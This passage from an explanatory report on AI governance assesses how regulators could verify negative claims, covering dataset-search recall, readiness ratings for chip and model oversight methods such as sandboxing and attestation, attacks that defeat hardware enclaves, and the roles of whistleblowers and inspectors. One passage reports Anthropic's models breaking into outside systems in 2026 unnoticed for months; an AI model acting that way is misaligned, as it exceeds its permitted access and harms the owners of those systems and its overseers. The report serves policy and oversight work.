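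The program looked for documents about three microbes, which stood in for more dangerous ones. It used a keyword method that gives more weight to rare words. Because the team already knew which documents were relevant, it could measure how many of them the search found.

| Search term | Relevant documents found | Flagged documents that were relevant |
|---|---|---|
| "subtilis", a soil bacterium | 79% | 79% |
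| "RSV", a respiratory virus | 60% | 11% |
| "influenza" | 57% | 21% |

For a negative claim, the share of relevant documents found matters most. The influenza search would miss a single relevant document 43% of the time, so finding nothing would be weak evidence that the document was absent. If the data contained five such documents and the search's misses were independent, it would miss all five about 1.5% of the time. The real misses were probably not independent, since many of the missed documents were about products and reagents. A search for the exact text of a named book should do better than a search for a topic, but could miss paraphrases.

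The trial did not solve the problem of a dishonest developer. OpenMined acknowledges that evaluators need a way to confirm that the developer ran the approved program on the promised data. Running the search in a TEE could help, though the evaluator would still need evidence that the searched data was the data used in training.

### How ready are the methods?

Two surveys from 2026 rate how close such methods are to practical use. Ansari's hardware survey, from April, covers 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI chips. Ansari's September survey covers 20 ways to oversee models after training. Both use a four-point scale:

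- "Currently deployable" means that the basic technology is in use, or in the hardware survey that at least a functional prototype exists.
- "Near-term" means that it needs engineering but no fundamental research.
- "Requires R&D" means that important parts are missing.
- "Speculative" means that it is only a concept.

The table gives the ratings for methods that could support negative claims.

| Method | Claim it could help support | Rating |
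|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | The site has no undeclared machines | Currently deployable |
| Power monitoring | The site is running no large undeclared job | Currently deployable, for rough detection |
| Chip registry | The owner has no unlisted chips | Near-term |
| TEE attestation of work on AI chips | Training did not use a certain dataset | Requires R&D |
| Proof of training | Training did not use a certain dataset | Requires R&D |
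| Counting operations on the chip | No training run passed a set size | Requires R&D |
| Tool permissions and sandboxing | The agent made no unauthorised tool call | Currently deployable |
| Signed tool calls | Nobody altered the record of a call | Currently deployable |
| TEE attestation of a model in use | Prompts reached only approved software | Near-term |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a model's output | The operator did not substitute another model | Requires R&D |

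The first six ratings come from the hardware survey and the last four from the September survey. A high rating means that the technology exists, not that a regulator can rely on it against someone trying to cheat. For example, signed tool calls let an AI provider recognise its own records when they are returned, but no provider in the survey offered a version that lets an outsider verify where a call came from.

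The September survey therefore also rates each method against 12 kinds of adversary, one for each combination of three capability levels and four roles: the developer, the company deploying the model, the user, and anyone who modifies the model. TEE attestation is adequate against two of the 12, partly adequate against six, inadequate against one and irrelevant to three. Signed tool calls do better, as they are adequate against five and partly adequate against four. Zero-knowledge proofs, which no provider in the survey offers, are inadequate in all three cases where they apply.

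These ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the 20 in the September survey, agreed on five, and was one step more cautious on the other two. The hardware survey used no expert panel. One of its reasons for doubting attestation on AI chips is also out of date. It reports that the confidential mode on GPUs doesn't support several GPUs working together, but the Blackwell tests used eight. The cautious rating is still reasonable, because training a leading model takes thousands of GPUs.

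Ansari advises governments not to pass rules that depend on methods that still need research, because a mandate nobody can enforce damages the regulator's credibility. Regulators could not yet enforce a rule requiring cryptographic proof of a large model's training data, but they could enforce one requiring attestation for a service that runs on independently hosted servers, as long as they accepted that the hardware can fail.

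### Who might cheat, and with what means?

How much a proof is worth also depends on who might want to fake it.

| Setting | Who might cheat | Means available | What might deter them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company before a customer | A rogue employee, or the company | Control of the software and often of the servers | Contracts, reputation, loss of business |
| A company before a regulator | Managers, or a team hiding a mistake | The same, plus control over what the company declares | Fines, inspections, employees who report it |
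| A state before a treaty partner | A government and the companies it can command | Secret sites, tampered chips, specialist laboratories | Discovery by inspectors or spies, and the collapse of the treaty |

Technical proof is most useful to the customer, who usually has no power to inspect anything. A bank that sends documents to an AI service mainly has to worry about careless staff, a rogue administrator or an unannounced software change. Attestation addresses all three, and the bank can insist that an independent cloud company house the servers.

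A regulator faces a more difficult opponent than a customer does, but has more power. Ansari expects companies to cheat mainly by exploiting software flaws or disguising their work, and expects physical attacks only from better-resourced groups. The expectation about physical attacks looks optimistic now that the parts for one cost $159. A regulator should therefore treat an attestation report from a company's own data centre much like a signed statement from the company, unless someone independent controls access to the servers. A regulator can also demand source code and documents, which a customer usually can't.

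A treaty partner has the least legal power and faces the most capable adversary, another state. That state could have a chip factory build the same hidden flaw into a whole production run, or do forbidden work at a secret site. Ansari considers TEE attestation well suited to regulation within a country but leaves it out of the core methods for a treaty. Those methods include physical inspection, supply-chain controls, counters on chips and proofs of training, and two of these four still need research. Counters on chips would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

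No international body yet has the power to carry out such inspections. Finland and Norway are leading an initiative for a body to monitor AI safety, and 20 other countries have signed it, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The EU backs the initiative, but the United States opposes international regulation.

### Must the hardware be tamper-proof?

No known hardware can resist every attack by a state that owns it. Ansari argues that governance hardware should instead be tamper-evident, so that an attack leaves traces inspectors can find. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors put seals and cameras on nuclear material. A government can still open a sealed container, but the seal shows inspectors that someone opened it. For companies, the hardware only has to make cheating more expensive than compliance.

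This is a sensible standard, but current TEEs do not meet it. The Battering RAM attack leaves no trace, and a DDRop attacker needs only a few minutes with the machine. Evidence of tampering would have to come from seals, cameras and guards that the prover does not control, and a regulator would have to pay for them.

Ansari also argues that physical attacks do not scale, because even a state could not open thousands of chips one by one. This is a good argument about attacks that change what each chip does, such as disabling a counter. It is weaker for forged reports, since one stolen attestation key can sign reports for any number of nonexistent machines. A registry would help, because inspectors could notice one registered chip reporting the work of a thousand.

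The nuclear comparison has other limits. Ansari points out that chips, unlike nuclear material, give off no radiation for border detectors to find, and that people can copy model weights once they have access. If an inspector finds a broken seal a month late, a regulator can reject the operator's claims for that month, but nobody can recall weights that have already leaked. Tamper evidence is therefore better suited to judging an operator's past claims than to protecting its secrets.

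Critics doubt that TEEs are a sound basis for regulation. Gloria Z writes that it is unclear whether their security assumptions are acceptable for governance. Chip makers do not promise that TEEs will withstand physical attacks. A regulator that required TEEs would also depend on a handful of American companies, which countries that import chips may object to. Some cryptography is built into the hardware, so if a method becomes insecure, the owner may have to replace the chip. This matters more now that AI systems have begun to find flaws in cryptography in use.

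Some official guidance overstates the security of hardware enclaves. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a security guide, repeats without comment a claim by the company Vaultody that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". A regulator that relied on this claim would accept reports it should question.

Attestation should not be a regulator's only evidence, as critics argue. But without it, the regulator often has only the operator's word about which software is running. Even imperfect attestation catches honest mistakes, such as loading the wrong version of a model. It also forces a dishonest operator to plan a technical attack instead of just making a false statement.

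### Inspectors, whistleblowers and liability

Technical proof is weakest at showing that a record is complete, and this is often where employees can help most. An engineer may know about a training run that nobody logged or a folder missing from the declared data. The European Commission runs a secure channel where people who work with AI providers can report violations, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Outsiders can use a separate complaint tool.

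Whistleblowers can report only what they know. When Anthropic's models broke into outside systems in 2026, the company did not notice for months, so no employee could have warned a regulator at the time. Automatic, independent network records could have revealed the intrusions even if nobody suspected them. Whistleblowers are better than such records at exposing deliberate concealment, but employees may keep quiet out of loyalty or fear, particularly when the dishonest party is their own government.

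Inspectors can follow up unexpected findings and question people, but they are few. Christoph reports that the AI Office's unit for the riskiest models is small and that even fewer outside experts are qualified to evaluate them. A report by the organisation Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Automated checks could save these inspectors time by confirming routine claims, as long as the office has people who can judge when to doubt a valid signature.

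Legal liability covers claims that no technical method can test, such as a company's promise that it holds no other copy of a dataset. It deters lying only if the company thinks it might be caught and the penalty is larger than the gain. A company can also make a false statement in good faith, as TikTok apparently did about its servers. Penalties for careless statements encourage companies to check a claim before making it, but do not provide a way to check.

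Suppose the AI Office doubts a developer's claim that it did not train a model on a certain pirate library. The office can already demand the training documentation and ask for an explanation of any gaps. If the developer agreed, outside experts could search the data. A commitment made during training would show that the developer had not edited the records since, and a test such as PRISM could add some independent evidence. Compute accounting could limit how much unrecorded training took place. If all this evidence supported the claim, the office would have good grounds to accept it for that model, though an employee's account of an unrecorded run could still overturn that conclusion.
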